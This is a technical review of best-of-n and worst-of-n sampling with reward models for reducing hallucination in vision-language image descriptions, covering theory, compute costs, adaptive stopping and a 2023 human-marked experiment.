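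Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, tested what the worst responses contribute. They trained a small text model to imitate its own best-of-n output, so it would need only one sample per prompt. Training on the best responses alone gave a marginal improvement. Adding the worst ones made much better use of the data, because each pair of best and worst responses also shows the model what to avoid.

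When a model is trained on the contrast alone, the objective depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the best and worst responses, so the model can satisfy it by making both less likely, provided that the worst one falls further. The lost probability shifts to other responses, which tended to be very long in these experiments. This would be a particular problem for image descriptions, where false objects tend to appear late. Gui and colleagues fixed it by combining the two objectives, which keeps the probability of the best response high.

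Picking the worst response from a larger pool does not necessarily give a more useful negative example. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) paired the best and worst responses from pools of 5 to 200 and trained four text models on the pairs with DPO. Larger pools brought no consistent improvement and often made the results worse. Pairs with the very worst response gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which suggests overfitting.

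Training usually worked best when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the mean. As a simpler substitute, Xiao and colleagues paired the best response in the whole pool with the worst of only 5 samples. This is a rough match, since the worst of 5 is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean if scores follow a normal distribution. With 400 samples per prompt, a Llama model trained this way had a length-corrected win rate of 49.1% on a test of instruction following, compared with 42.0% when trained on the best and worst of all 400.

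The exact choice of rejected response may matter less than these results suggest. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen response is the main limit on DPO, and cites experiments in which using the worst response as the rejected example worked about as well as using a random one. These results all concern general text quality, and a test on hallucination in image descriptions could come out differently.

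Best-and-worst pairs can also train a reward model. *West-of-N* (2024) reports that adding such pairs to human comparisons improved reward models about as much as collecting more human data. An existing reward model picked the best and worst responses, so the added pairs contained no new human judgments. The method can still help because a model is more likely to order the best and worst of several responses correctly than two similar ones.

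### What a reward model learns from best-and-worst pairs

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analysed mathematically whether a reward model trained on such pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss scores responses in the order of their true quality. They assumed that each response has a true quality, with no ties, and that whoever picks the best and worst of N responses never makes a mistake.

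Let F(y) be the probability that a random response is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. Then

P_best(y) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ and P_worst(y) = (1 − F⁻(y))ᴺ − (1 − F(y))ᴺ.

The second formula gives the probability that y is the worst of the N draws by taking the probability that all of them are at least as good as y and subtracting the probability that all of them are better.

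The clearest result applies when the best and worst responses come from two separate pools. With unlimited data, the learned reward is

r(y) = log(P_best(y) / P_worst(y)) + c,

where c depends only on the prompt. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this reward ranks all responses in their true order. The reason is that a better response is more likely to be the best of N relative to its chance of being the worst.

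In practice, both responses usually come from the same pool, so the exact result no longer holds and the ranking guarantee is only approximate. The best response in a pool always beats the worst, so the model can keep lowering its loss by pushing their scores further apart. The training data lacks the occasional reversals that occur with separate pools, which would indicate how close two responses are. If the model's scores are bounded, however, the differences between them approach those of the separate-pool case, with an error that shrinks exponentially as N grows.

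A larger N has a cost as well. Suppose a generator produces three descriptions with equal probability: one accurate, one with a small error and one mostly false. With separate pools, and leaving out pairs that contain the same description twice, the formulas give:

| N | Learned score gap between accurate and small error | Share of pairs that compare accurate with mostly false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 42% |
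| 4 | 4.2 | 68% |
| 8 | 8.7 | 93% |

The wider gap makes the correct order easier to learn, because the model's scores can be further off without reversing two responses, but the description with a small error almost disappears from the training pairs. Pukdee and colleagues call the size of the gap the margin, and they use connectivity to mean how well the training pairs cover the comparisons that matter later. Margins grow roughly in proportion to N, while connectivity tends to fall. Lower connectivity matters for best-of-n because a selector often has to choose between an accurate description and one with a small error.

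They advise using a large N when preference labels are scarce, and a small N when labels are cheap, with the saved computation used to make more pairs. In a synthetic test with separate draws, pairs with N = 2 matched or beat those with larger N once there were at least 8,192 pairs. (The rejected response in this test was random, but the version with worst responses showed the same pattern.) On real text prompts, where the rejected response was either a random one or the worst one from the same pool, larger N helped when there were few pairs. With many pairs, smaller N matched larger N but did not beat it.

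Pukdee and colleagues also found that the learned gap between two responses grows faster with N when the generator often produces responses of intermediate quality. For a reward model meant to detect hallucination, this suggests including many descriptions with only one or two small errors. But an imperfect scorer is also most likely to pick the wrong best or worst response in these cases, an error the theory leaves out.

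## What a larger n gains and what it costs

With more samples, the pool is more likely to contain an accurate response, but each extra sample adds less than the one before it. The compute required grows roughly in proportion to n.

### The chance of at least one accurate response

Suppose a share p of the generator's responses to a given image and prompt are free of hallucination. A single response contains an error with probability 1 − p, so n independent responses all contain one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one response is clean is therefore

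1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5%, this chance is 56% for n = 16 and 96% for n = 64. Reaching 95% takes 59 samples when p is 5% and 299 when p is 1%, or about 3/p samples when p is small.

The formula gives the success rate of best-of-n if the draws for a given prompt are independent and the scorer always ranks a clean response above one with an error. The draws are usually independent, because the program samples each response separately from the same distribution. They would not be independent if the program asked for 16 different descriptions in one response, or if several candidates shared the same opening sentences. No real reward model ranks responses perfectly, so the formula gives an upper limit on the actual success rate.

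*RSRCC* (2026), a benchmark about changes between remote-sensing images, applies the same formula to the chance that at least one candidate scores above a threshold. That version doesn't need a perfect scorer, but a high-scoring candidate may still be wrong.

An oracle can be much more accurate than a real selector. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested vision-language models on finding the right point on a screenshot. An oracle choosing among eight samples was 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points more accurate than greedy decoding, depending on the model. But the correct answers that greedy decoding missed often appeared only once or twice among the eight samples, so a selector that picked the most central point was unlikely to choose them. A reward model scores each candidate separately, so it could in principle pick a correct answer that appears only once.

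### When every sample contains the same error

The value of p belongs to one image and one prompt, and an average over many images can be misleading. Take three invented images with very different values of p:

| | n = 1 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image with p = 50% | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Image with p = 5% | 5% | 56% | 96% |
| Image with p = 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the three | 18% | 52% | 65% |
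| If p were 18% for every image | 18% | 96% | over 99.9% |

No value of n helps with the third image, because the generator never produces a clean response. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) calls such a case a blind spot. A limited number of samples cannot prove that a blind spot exists. If p is 0.1%, there is a 94% chance that all 64 samples will contain an error, just as they would if p were 0.

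Errors that recur in every sample are common in text models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models on science and trivia questions. Whenever a model's greedy answer was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the greedy one. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this pattern holds for image descriptions, repeated sampling can fix a smaller share of the remaining errors as generators improve. A higher temperature would probably have made some of the self-consistent errors vary, but it might also have added new errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a similar problem in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a reading test, where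 ten independent responses were identical for about 12% of the model's hallucinations.

Those tests used short answers. Long descriptions rarely repeat word for word, but they can mention the same false object in different words. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) finds that the newest vision-language models it tested still repeat errors about objects across calls. Calling the same model again helped mainly by removing false items that did not recur.

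Strong expectations about what an image should contain are one likely cause. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models counted the legs of animals in pictures edited to add an extra leg. They were right 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. The test did not use repeated sampling, so it is unclear how much best-of-n would help. If p, the chance that a single sample is correct, were 2.12% for every picture, 16 samples would include a correct count 29% of the time, and 64 samples 75% of the time. But if the models always got about 2% of the pictures right and never the rest, extra samples would add nothing.

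Models that reason before answering may repeat their errors more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 text models with reasoning mode on and off, drawing eight answers to each problem. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, for both models and on all five benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on one set of math problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. Repeated errors hurt majority voting more than best-of-n, which needs only one correct candidate. Reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%.

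Changing the source of the candidates is likely to help with a blind spot more than increasing n. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, so a pool with candidates from both models would have fewer blind spots. *From Seeing to Reporting* also found that a different model, or a closer crop of the image, helped more than repeated calls in several tasks, including counting.

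### Why progress is slow over many images

For a single image, the failure rate (1 − p)ⁿ falls exponentially because each extra sample multiplies it by 1 − p. The average over many images falls much more slowly. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/(n + 1), which is 5.9% at n = 16 and 1.5% at n = 64. If p were 50% for every image, the failure rate at n = 16 would be 1 in 65,536.

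Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this difference in data from text models that had attempted 128 mathematics problems many times. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, but the average across problems followed a power law, proportional to n⁻ᵇ for some constant b. This happened because a small group of problems with extremely low values of p made up most of the failures once the model had solved the others. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law appears when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ and, under mild conditions, only then.

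*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that b is usually below 1. At b = 0.5, each halving of the failure rate takes four times as many samples. These results come from tasks with answers that a program can check. Image descriptions should show the same pattern if the generator gets some images right only very rarely.

### How much selection improves the average

A description with one small error is better than one with five, so it also matters how far selection lowers the average hallucination rate. Assume that the scores of responses to one image follow a normal distribution, and measure them in standard deviations from their mean, with higher scores being better. All n scores fall below z with probability Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single one does. The expected best score is then

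Eₙ = ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz,

where φ is the normal density. This comes to 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64.

A high score is only useful if it reflects accuracy. Let S be a response's score and T its true accuracy, both in standard deviations from their means for that image. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

T = ρS + noise,

where the noise averages zero and is unrelated to S. Selection depends only on S, so the noise still averages zero among the selected responses. The expected gain in true accuracy is therefore ρ·Eₙ. By symmetry, worst-of-n lowers accuracy by the same amount.

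For example, suppose descriptions of an image are 20% false on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points:

| n | Expected best score | Best-of-n, ρ = 0.5 | Worst-of-n, ρ = 0.5 | Oracle (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 15.9% | 24.1% | 11.8% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 12.9% | 27.1% | 5.9% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 10.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |

Going from 4 to 16 samples lowers the hallucination rate by about 3 points, or 0.25 points per extra sample. Going from 16 to 64 lowers it by 2.3 points, or 0.05 per extra sample. Gains slow down because a new sample helps only if it beats the best one so far, which becomes less likely as the best one improves. Eₙ never exceeds √(2 ln n), so it grows very slowly. Doubling the gain of best-of-16 would take about 3,000 samples.

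Improving the reward model can help more than increasing n. In this example, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.66 at n = 16 gives the same result as quadrupling n to 64. The relevant ρ is the correlation among responses to the same image. A scorer could have a high correlation over a whole dataset and still be useless for selection if its scores reflect how difficult each image is but not which descriptions of that image are better.

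Real hallucination rates are not normally distributed, because they cannot fall below zero. If most responses have few errors and some have many, worst-of-n will move further from the average than best-of-n.

Returns also diminish when responses are compared by rank, which doesn't require assuming that scores are normally distributed. If we draw n + 1 responses, set one aside at random and there are no ties, that response has the highest score with probability 1/(n + 1), so the best of the other n beats it with probability n/(n + 1). This is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98.5% for n = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the win rate can't exceed n/(n + 1). These wins are based on the reward model's scores, so an independent judge of accuracy could give a much lower figure.

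### Why long descriptions need more samples

At the 10% error rate per object mention assumed earlier, a description with 8 mentions has a 43% chance of containing no false objects. Six samples are enough for a 95% chance of at least one clean description. With 30 mentions, the chance that a description is clean falls to 4.2%, and 70 samples are needed to reach the same 95%.

The average error rate is also harder to improve in longer texts, because good and bad sentences tend to cancel out. If sentences vary in quality independently, the standard deviation of the error rate is half as large for 16-sentence descriptions as for 4-sentence ones. Best-of-4 improves the shorter descriptions by 1.03 standard deviations. The same absolute improvement in the longer ones is 2.06 standard deviations, which takes about 32 samples.

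*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves a general version of this result. When the score is an average over independent parts, the n needed for a given gain grows exponentially with the number of parts. Choosing each part separately avoids this growth, but the scorer then has to run at every step. In real descriptions, an early mistake can lead to others, so the sentences are not independent. Whole descriptions therefore vary more in quality than the independence assumption implies, and selecting among them should work somewhat better.

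### How far selection moves the outputs

Best-of-n changes the distribution of responses that users receive, and researchers measure this change with the KL divergence. If the generator writes response y with probability π(y) and best-of-n returns it with probability πₙ(y), the KL divergence is the average of log(πₙ(y)/π(y)) over the responses that best-of-n returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

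A simple formula follows from the ranks. Let u be the share of the generator's responses that score no higher than y. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The best of n has a rank below u only if all n samples do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the selected responses gives

log n − (n − 1)/n.

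The result is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. It does not depend on the scores themselves or on response length.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their simplest counterexample is a generator with two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the good one, and the KL divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit.

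The derivation assumes that the same response never appears twice in a pool. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula overstates the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely response. If no single wording of a description has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 64 is below 0.01 nats, so the formula is accurate for long descriptions sampled at a normal temperature. It can be far too high for short answers. If the generator always gives the same response, for example, the true KL divergence is zero for any n.

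For such cases, they derived another upper bound, the average of log((1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε), where ε is the generator's probability for the selected response. In the two-response example, this gives the correct 0.69 nats at n = 16, but for very unlikely responses it is too high by almost 1 nat. They combined the two bounds into an estimator that stayed close to the true value in their numerical tests.

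The KL divergence measures how strong the selection is, not whether the selected responses are better. A low divergence suggests that the generator's other abilities are largely intact, so researchers often plot a method's gains against the divergence. With the old formula, these plots sometimes made best-of-n look worse than it was, but never better. The divergence also matters because strong selection on an imperfect score can eventually reduce quality.

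### Soft Best-of-n

In ordinary best-of-n, one number controls both the size of the pool and the strength of selection. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* separates them by choosing the winner at random, with better odds for higher scores:

1. Draw n responses from the generator.
2. Score them, and give response i the probability exp(rᵢ/λ) divided by the sum of exp(rⱼ/λ) over all n responses, where r is the score.
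3. Return one response drawn with these probabilities.

The parameter λ works like the temperature in token sampling. As λ approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. As it grows very large, the method returns a random candidate, which is the same as sampling the generator once.

Consider the invented pool from earlier, in which responses A to D scored 0.55, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.10 and were 20%, 5%, 0% and 40% false:

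| λ | A | B | C | D | Average share of false words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (best-of-4) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 59% | 36% | under 0.1% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 36% | 33% | 9% | 9.8% |
| very large | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 16.3% |

A little randomness helps here because the scorer slightly underrates C, the most accurate response. If the scorer had ranked the pool correctly, any randomness would have made the result worse.

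As n increases with λ fixed, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution, which is proportional to π(y)·exp(r(y)/λ). The tilted distribution has the highest expected score of any distribution with the same KL divergence from the generator. The paper proves that the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and the method's output is at most ε whenever λ is at least 1/log(1 + 4nε). For ε = 0.1, this guarantee holds when λ is at least 0.50 at n = 16 and 0.30 at n = 64. For smaller λ, the same guarantee requires more samples.

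A developer can therefore choose λ based on how much they trust the reward model, then choose n based on how much compute they have. Extra samples bring the output closer to the tilted distribution without strengthening selection beyond it. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt has no effect, as in ordinary best-of-n, but doubling the scores has the same effect as halving λ. The paper is theoretical and leaves tests on real generators to future work. The method takes as much compute as ordinary best-of-n with the same n, even though it sometimes passes over the highest-scoring candidate.

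### Compute and waiting time

Best-of-n requires n generations and n scoring passes. It takes somewhat less than n times the computation of a single response if the program processes the image and prompt once and reuses the result for every candidate.

As a rough guide, the computation for each token is proportional to the size of the model. Suppose an image and its prompt take up 600 tokens and each description has 200. A single response then costs 800 units, where one unit is the cost of running the generator on one token. Sixteen responses cost 600 + 16 × 200 = 3,800 units. A scorer of the same size reads the same text and costs another 3,800, so the total is 9.5 times the cost of a single response. The size of the scorer changes this a great deal:

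| Size of scorer relative to generator | Cost of best-of-16 | Cost of best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| one tenth | 5 times a single response | 18 times |
| the same | 9.5 times | 34 times |
| ten times | 52 times | 184 times |

If the scorer rereads the image for every candidate, the compute needed for best-of-16 with a scorer of the same size rises from 9.5 to 21 times. A large scorer may still be worth the compute, because in the normal model above, a scorer with ρ = 0.9 achieves slightly more with 4 samples than one with ρ = 0.5 does with 16.

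These figures count arithmetic rather than time. A scorer that outputs a number needs only one pass, so scoring takes a smaller share of the time than of the arithmetic, unless the scorer also writes out an assessment.

A server can generate the n responses in parallel because they do not depend on each other. This saves waiting time but no computation. If one response takes 5 seconds, 16 in a row take 80 seconds, while 16 in parallel may take slightly more than 5. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) gives three reasons why a larger batch can still take longer: some responses may have to wait if the server is full, the batch is not complete until its longest response is, and each additional response slightly slows the others.

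Some methods save computation by scoring unfinished responses and abandoning those with low scores. This could work poorly for image descriptions, where false objects tend to appear late in the text.

### Choosing n for each prompt

A fixed n wastes samples when an early response is already good. The simplest alternative is to draw one response at a time and stop at the first whose reward reaches a threshold, which Beirami and colleagues analyse as "rewind-and-repeat". If a share w of responses reaches the threshold, the method takes 1/w draws on average, and the accepted response beats an ordinary one with probability 1 − w/2. With w = 1/16, it averages 16 draws and wins 96.9% of the time, compared with at most 94.1% for best-of-16. For the same average number of draws, its outputs also move further from the generator's normal ones, with a KL divergence of 2.77 nats instead of 1.84 or less.

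Jacobson and colleagues calculate that the best possible rule of this kind needs an average of 20.5 responses to match best-of-40, a saving of almost 49%. But drawing responses one at a time makes the user wait, so they propose at most two batches:

1. Draw a first batch in parallel, score it, and record the best score and the time taken.
2. Estimate u, the share of the generator's responses to this prompt that would score below the current best.
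3. For each possible size N of a second batch, calculate the expected improvement in u and subtract the cost of the extra responses and the extra waiting time.
4. If the result is positive for any size, draw a second batch of the size with the largest result. Otherwise stop.
5. Return the response with the highest score from all batches.

The expected improvement has a simple formula:

N/(N + 1) − u + uᴺ⁺¹/(N + 1).

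Timing the first batch is useful because a slow first batch usually means the server is busy and the second will be slow too. Suppose each response carries a penalty of 0.001 and each second of waiting a penalty of 0.002, in the same units as u. If u is 0.90, a second batch of 16 has an expected improvement of 0.051. On a fast server that needs 5 seconds, the total penalty is 0.026, so the batch is worth drawing, though a batch of 27 would be better still. On a slow server that needs 25 seconds, the penalty is 0.066 and the program should stop. If u is 0.98, the expected improvement is only 0.003, and the program should stop on either server.

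Jacobson and colleagues tested the method in simulations with four text models, three reward models and two sets of prompts. They measured how much it saved compared with best-of-40 at the same average quality, counting both responses and waiting time as costs:

| How a batch's time depends on its size | Cost of one second, in responses | Saved without using the measured time | Saved using the measured time |
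|---|---|---|---|
| waiting has no cost | 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| not at all | 10 | −0.3% | 0.5% |
| not at all | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| partly proportional | 10 | −0.5% | 2.6% |
| partly proportional | 100 | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| fully proportional | 10 | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| fully proportional | 100 | 9.9% | 28.2% |

They expect a typical server to fall between the two extremes, so a saving of about 2.6% is the most realistic figure. Even this assumes highly variable waiting times and a second batch whose time is fully predictable from the first. Much of the potential saving is lost because the program has to estimate u. With the true value of u, the two savings of 2.6% would have been 11.3% and 6.5%.

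Using u to reduce hallucination also has a drawback, because u compares a response only with the generator's other responses to the same prompt. If all descriptions of an image are accurate, the program may generate a second batch just to find a slightly higher score. If all of them contain the same false object, it may stop with a high u and return a false description. A sentence classifier's probabilities are comparable across images, so the program could instead stop as soon as every sentence in a response is, say, 95% likely to be accurate, and warn the user if no response reaches that level.

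Waiting time matters less when a developer wants to describe a large collection of images. For such jobs, Meir and colleagues propose trying each problem once, setting aside those with an accepted answer, and then going through the rest again. This avoids spending most of the attempts on a few problems that the generator almost never solves. They prove that this method solves more problems with the same number of attempts than working on each problem until it is solved. The advantage remains with an imperfect checker, as long as it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. But repeated attempts give the checker more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 5% of false descriptions and its mistakes are independent, it has a 56% chance of accepting a false description within 16 attempts at an image that the generator always gets wrong.

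## The 2023 experiment on image descriptions

The gain from selection depends on how closely the reward model's scores track accuracy, which only an experiment can measure. Gunjal and colleagues used their classifier to choose among descriptions of the same photograph. People then marked the errors in the descriptions it chose and in the generators' ordinary output. The generators had about 7 billion parameters and made far more mistakes than current models, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest. The experiment is still worth studying because it tested both best-of-n and worst-of-n sampling and relied on human judgment.

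### How the test worked

The test used prompts from M-HalDetect and 50 photographs from COCO's validation set that were not in M-HalDetect. People marked the errors using the same instructions as for the training data. The results below give the share of accurate words, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate (false words divided by all words, excluding analysis).

Gunjal and colleagues considered using GPT-4 as a judge, as other researchers were doing. Its public interface did not yet accept images, so it had to work from captions and lists of object positions. In a trial, GPT-4 often missed hallucinations and penalized correct statements.

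The main generator was InstructBLIP, which had the lowest rate of false objects among recent models in an earlier comparison. The published version of the paper adds two other 2023 models, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl. The baseline for each generator is the description it produces with greedy decoding.

The paper also tests fine-grained direct preference optimization (FDPO), which trains InstructBLIP on the marked spans instead of selecting among its responses. One version ignores analysis spans, while the other trains the model to avoid them.

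### Results

| Generator | Method | Reward score (lower is better) | Typical probability per sentence | Accurate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | greedy | 0.97 | 0.38 | 71% |
| InstructBLIP | best-of-16 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 82% |
| InstructBLIP | best-of-64 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 87% |
| InstructBLIP | worst-of-64 | 1.76 | 0.17 | 53% |
| InstructBLIP | FDPO ignoring analysis, temperature 0 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 83% |
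| InstructBLIP | FDPO ignoring analysis, temperature 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 75% |
| InstructBLIP | FDPO avoiding analysis, temperature 0 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 70% |
| InstructBLIP | FDPO avoiding analysis, temperature 1 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 58% |
| LLaVA | greedy | 0.383 | 0.68 | 80.5% |
| LLaVA | best-of-16 | 0.159 | 0.85 | 83.4% |
| mPLUG-Owl | greedy | 1.26 | 0.28 | 47.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl | best-of-16 | 0.595 | 0.55 | 70.7% |

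The fourth column is a conversion of the reward score, explained below. The other figures come from Gunjal and colleagues.

Selection lowered the hallucination rate of all three generators:

| Method, compared with greedy decoding | False words before | False words after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, best-of-64 | 29% | 13% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP, best-of-16 | 29% | 18% | 38% |
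| LLaVA, best-of-16 | 19.5% | 16.6% | 15% |
| mPLUG-Owl, best-of-16 | 52.4% | 29.3% | 44% |

The paper's headline figure of 55% is for 64 samples. The first 16 samples achieved about two thirds of that improvement.

The abstract of the published paper gives a 57% reduction for mPLUG-Owl, but in the results table false words fall from 52.4% to 29.3%, a 44% reduction. A 57% reduction would leave 22.5%, so the difference is too large to come from rounding, and Gunjal and colleagues do not explain it. The 44% is the safer figure to cite because readers can check it against the table.

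The better version of FDPO reduced false words to 17%, a relative reduction of 41%. This is about as good as best-of-16 but needs only one response per image. Even at temperature 1, this version was more accurate than the original model's greedy output. Training the model to avoid analysis did not help, and at temperature 1 its descriptions were 42% false. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis, and a model trained to avoid that sentence may keep writing after it runs out of accurate things to describe. An earlier version of the paper lists a reward score of 0.87 for two other FDPO models, but people did not mark those models' descriptions.

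### What the reward scores mean

Because the reward score is an average of −log p, a score of s corresponds to a typical probability of exp(−s) that a sentence contains no hallucination. This probability is 0.38 for InstructBLIP's greedy descriptions, 0.77 for the best of 64 and 0.17 for the worst of 64.

These probabilities are lower than the accurate shares partly because one false word makes a whole sentence inaccurate, and partly because the logarithm gives extra weight to the worst sentences.

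The program chose the descriptions for their low scores, so the drop from 0.97 to 0.26 is not evidence that they became more accurate. Even if the scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the best of 64 would on average beat the mean by 2.34 standard deviations. Gunjal and colleagues also plot the average reward score as n increases and find diminishing returns. Random scores would produce a flattening curve too, so readers can learn little about accuracy from the plot alone.

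Human marking avoids this problem because the people who mark the errors do not use the scores. Their results also show that a change in score is a poor measure of a change in accuracy. With best-of-16, the reward score improved by 0.61 for InstructBLIP and 0.67 for mPLUG-Owl, but the accurate share rose by 11 percentage points for InstructBLIP and 23 for mPLUG-Owl.

### Do the scores follow human judgments?

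Gunjal and colleagues report a strong correlation between reward scores and human scores. Across the twelve rows of the table, the correlation is −0.91 (negative because a lower reward score is better). It is −0.93 among the seven rows that involve no selection, so selection did not create this pattern.

However, each row is an average over many images, which removes most of the noise that makes selection difficult. The rows also differ in generator and training. Selection depends on the correlation among descriptions of one photograph, which these averages do not measure.

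*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a text-only judge on 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Best-of-4 sampling with the judge achieved 21% of an oracle's improvement over a random choice. The judge also gave many responses the same score, a problem that a classifier with continuous probabilities largely avoids.

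A reward model's ability to rank responses to the same prompt does not guarantee that it can compare responses across prompts either. In one set of experiments in *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) compared how well reward models selected good responses from a pool covering many prompts. The model best at ranking responses to the same prompt selected a worse set than one trained to match each prompt's average rating.

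The gap between best-of-64 (87% accurate) and worst-of-64 (53%) is better evidence that selecting with the reward model affects accuracy, because both picks describe the same photograph. The greedy baseline was 16 points below the best picks and 18 above the worst, which suggests that the reward model did more than identify a few very bad descriptions.

This gap does not show how close the reward model came to an oracle. To measure that, people would have had to mark all 64 candidates for each of the 50 images, 3,200 descriptions in total.

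### How much 50 images can show

Gunjal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for locating errors in long captions, reports that M-HalDetect descriptions average about 80 words. If the test descriptions were similar in length, each accurate share comes from roughly 4,000 words. Treating every word as independent would give InstructBLIP's greedy result a margin of error of only 1.4 points.

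But errors cluster, because one false object can make a whole sentence false. If the accurate share varied between descriptions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points. Ignoring this clustering is a common mistake. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for analyzing evaluations, cites research in which standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

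For comparisons between methods, the important quantity is how much the difference varies from image to image. With 50 images, an ordinary 95% interval excludes zero if the average difference is more than 0.28 standard deviations of the per-image differences. This gives a limit for each comparison:

| Comparison | Difference in accurate share | Interval excludes zero if the standard deviation is below |
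|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, best-of-64 and worst-of-64 | 34 points | 123 points |
| mPLUG-Owl, best-of-16 and greedy | 23 points | 83 points |
| InstructBLIP, best-of-64 and greedy | 16 points | 58 points |
| InstructBLIP, best-of-16 and greedy | 11 points | 40 points |
| InstructBLIP, best-of-64 and best-of-16 | 5 points | 18 points |
| LLaVA, best-of-16 and greedy | 2.9 points | 10 points |

The standard deviation cannot exceed 100 points, so the difference between the best and worst picks is almost certainly real. An 80-word description has four or five sentences, so one false sentence can change the share of it that is accurate by about 20 points. A standard deviation of 20 to 30 points therefore seems plausible. In that case, the improvements over greedy decoding for InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl are probably real, but the improvement for LLaVA and the extra gain from 64 samples could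 be due to chance.

These limits are approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that standard intervals are often unreliable on small test sets, whether the questions are independent or come in groups. The relative reductions are even less certain than the differences in points. The measured hallucination rates of 29% and 13% give a reduction of 55%, but true rates of 25% and 17% would give 32%, and true rates of 33% and 9% would give 73%.

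Human marking also adds some error. In the agreement study on ten images, two of the paper's authors gave the same label to 83% of the words, and their labels matched the annotators' 81% of the time. Random disagreement usually makes good and bad methods look more alike, so it would tend to hide a real improvement. Systematic bias could make a method look better than it is, for example if the people marking the test descriptions knew which method had produced each one. The paper's account of the evaluation does not mention whether they knew.

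### The missing random sample

A comparison with greedy decoding cannot separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of random sampling. Separating them would require people to mark a randomly sampled description of each test image, generated at temperature 1 like the training data, but the results table does not include this baseline.

Two rough estimates of the missing figure disagree. If accuracy is distributed symmetrically and the reward model is equally good at finding the best and the worst descriptions, the average candidate lies halfway between the two picks, at 70%, which is almost the same as greedy decoding. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the accurate share of the two FDPO models by 8 and 12 points, and a similar drop for the original InstructBLIP would put the average candidate at about 60%. Best-of-64 would then have added around 27 points, of which about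 11 only made up for the loss from random sampling.

Neither estimate changes the 16-point advantage over greedy decoding. The estimates matter for predicting results at a different temperature or a different n, because those predictions start from the average candidate.

### More generic descriptions

Gunjal and colleagues noticed that some descriptions had become slightly more generic, and possibly less precise. They see this as a hint of overfitting to the training objective. They do not specify whether they mean the selected descriptions, the FDPO models or both. They did not measure coverage, so the size of the effect is unknown.

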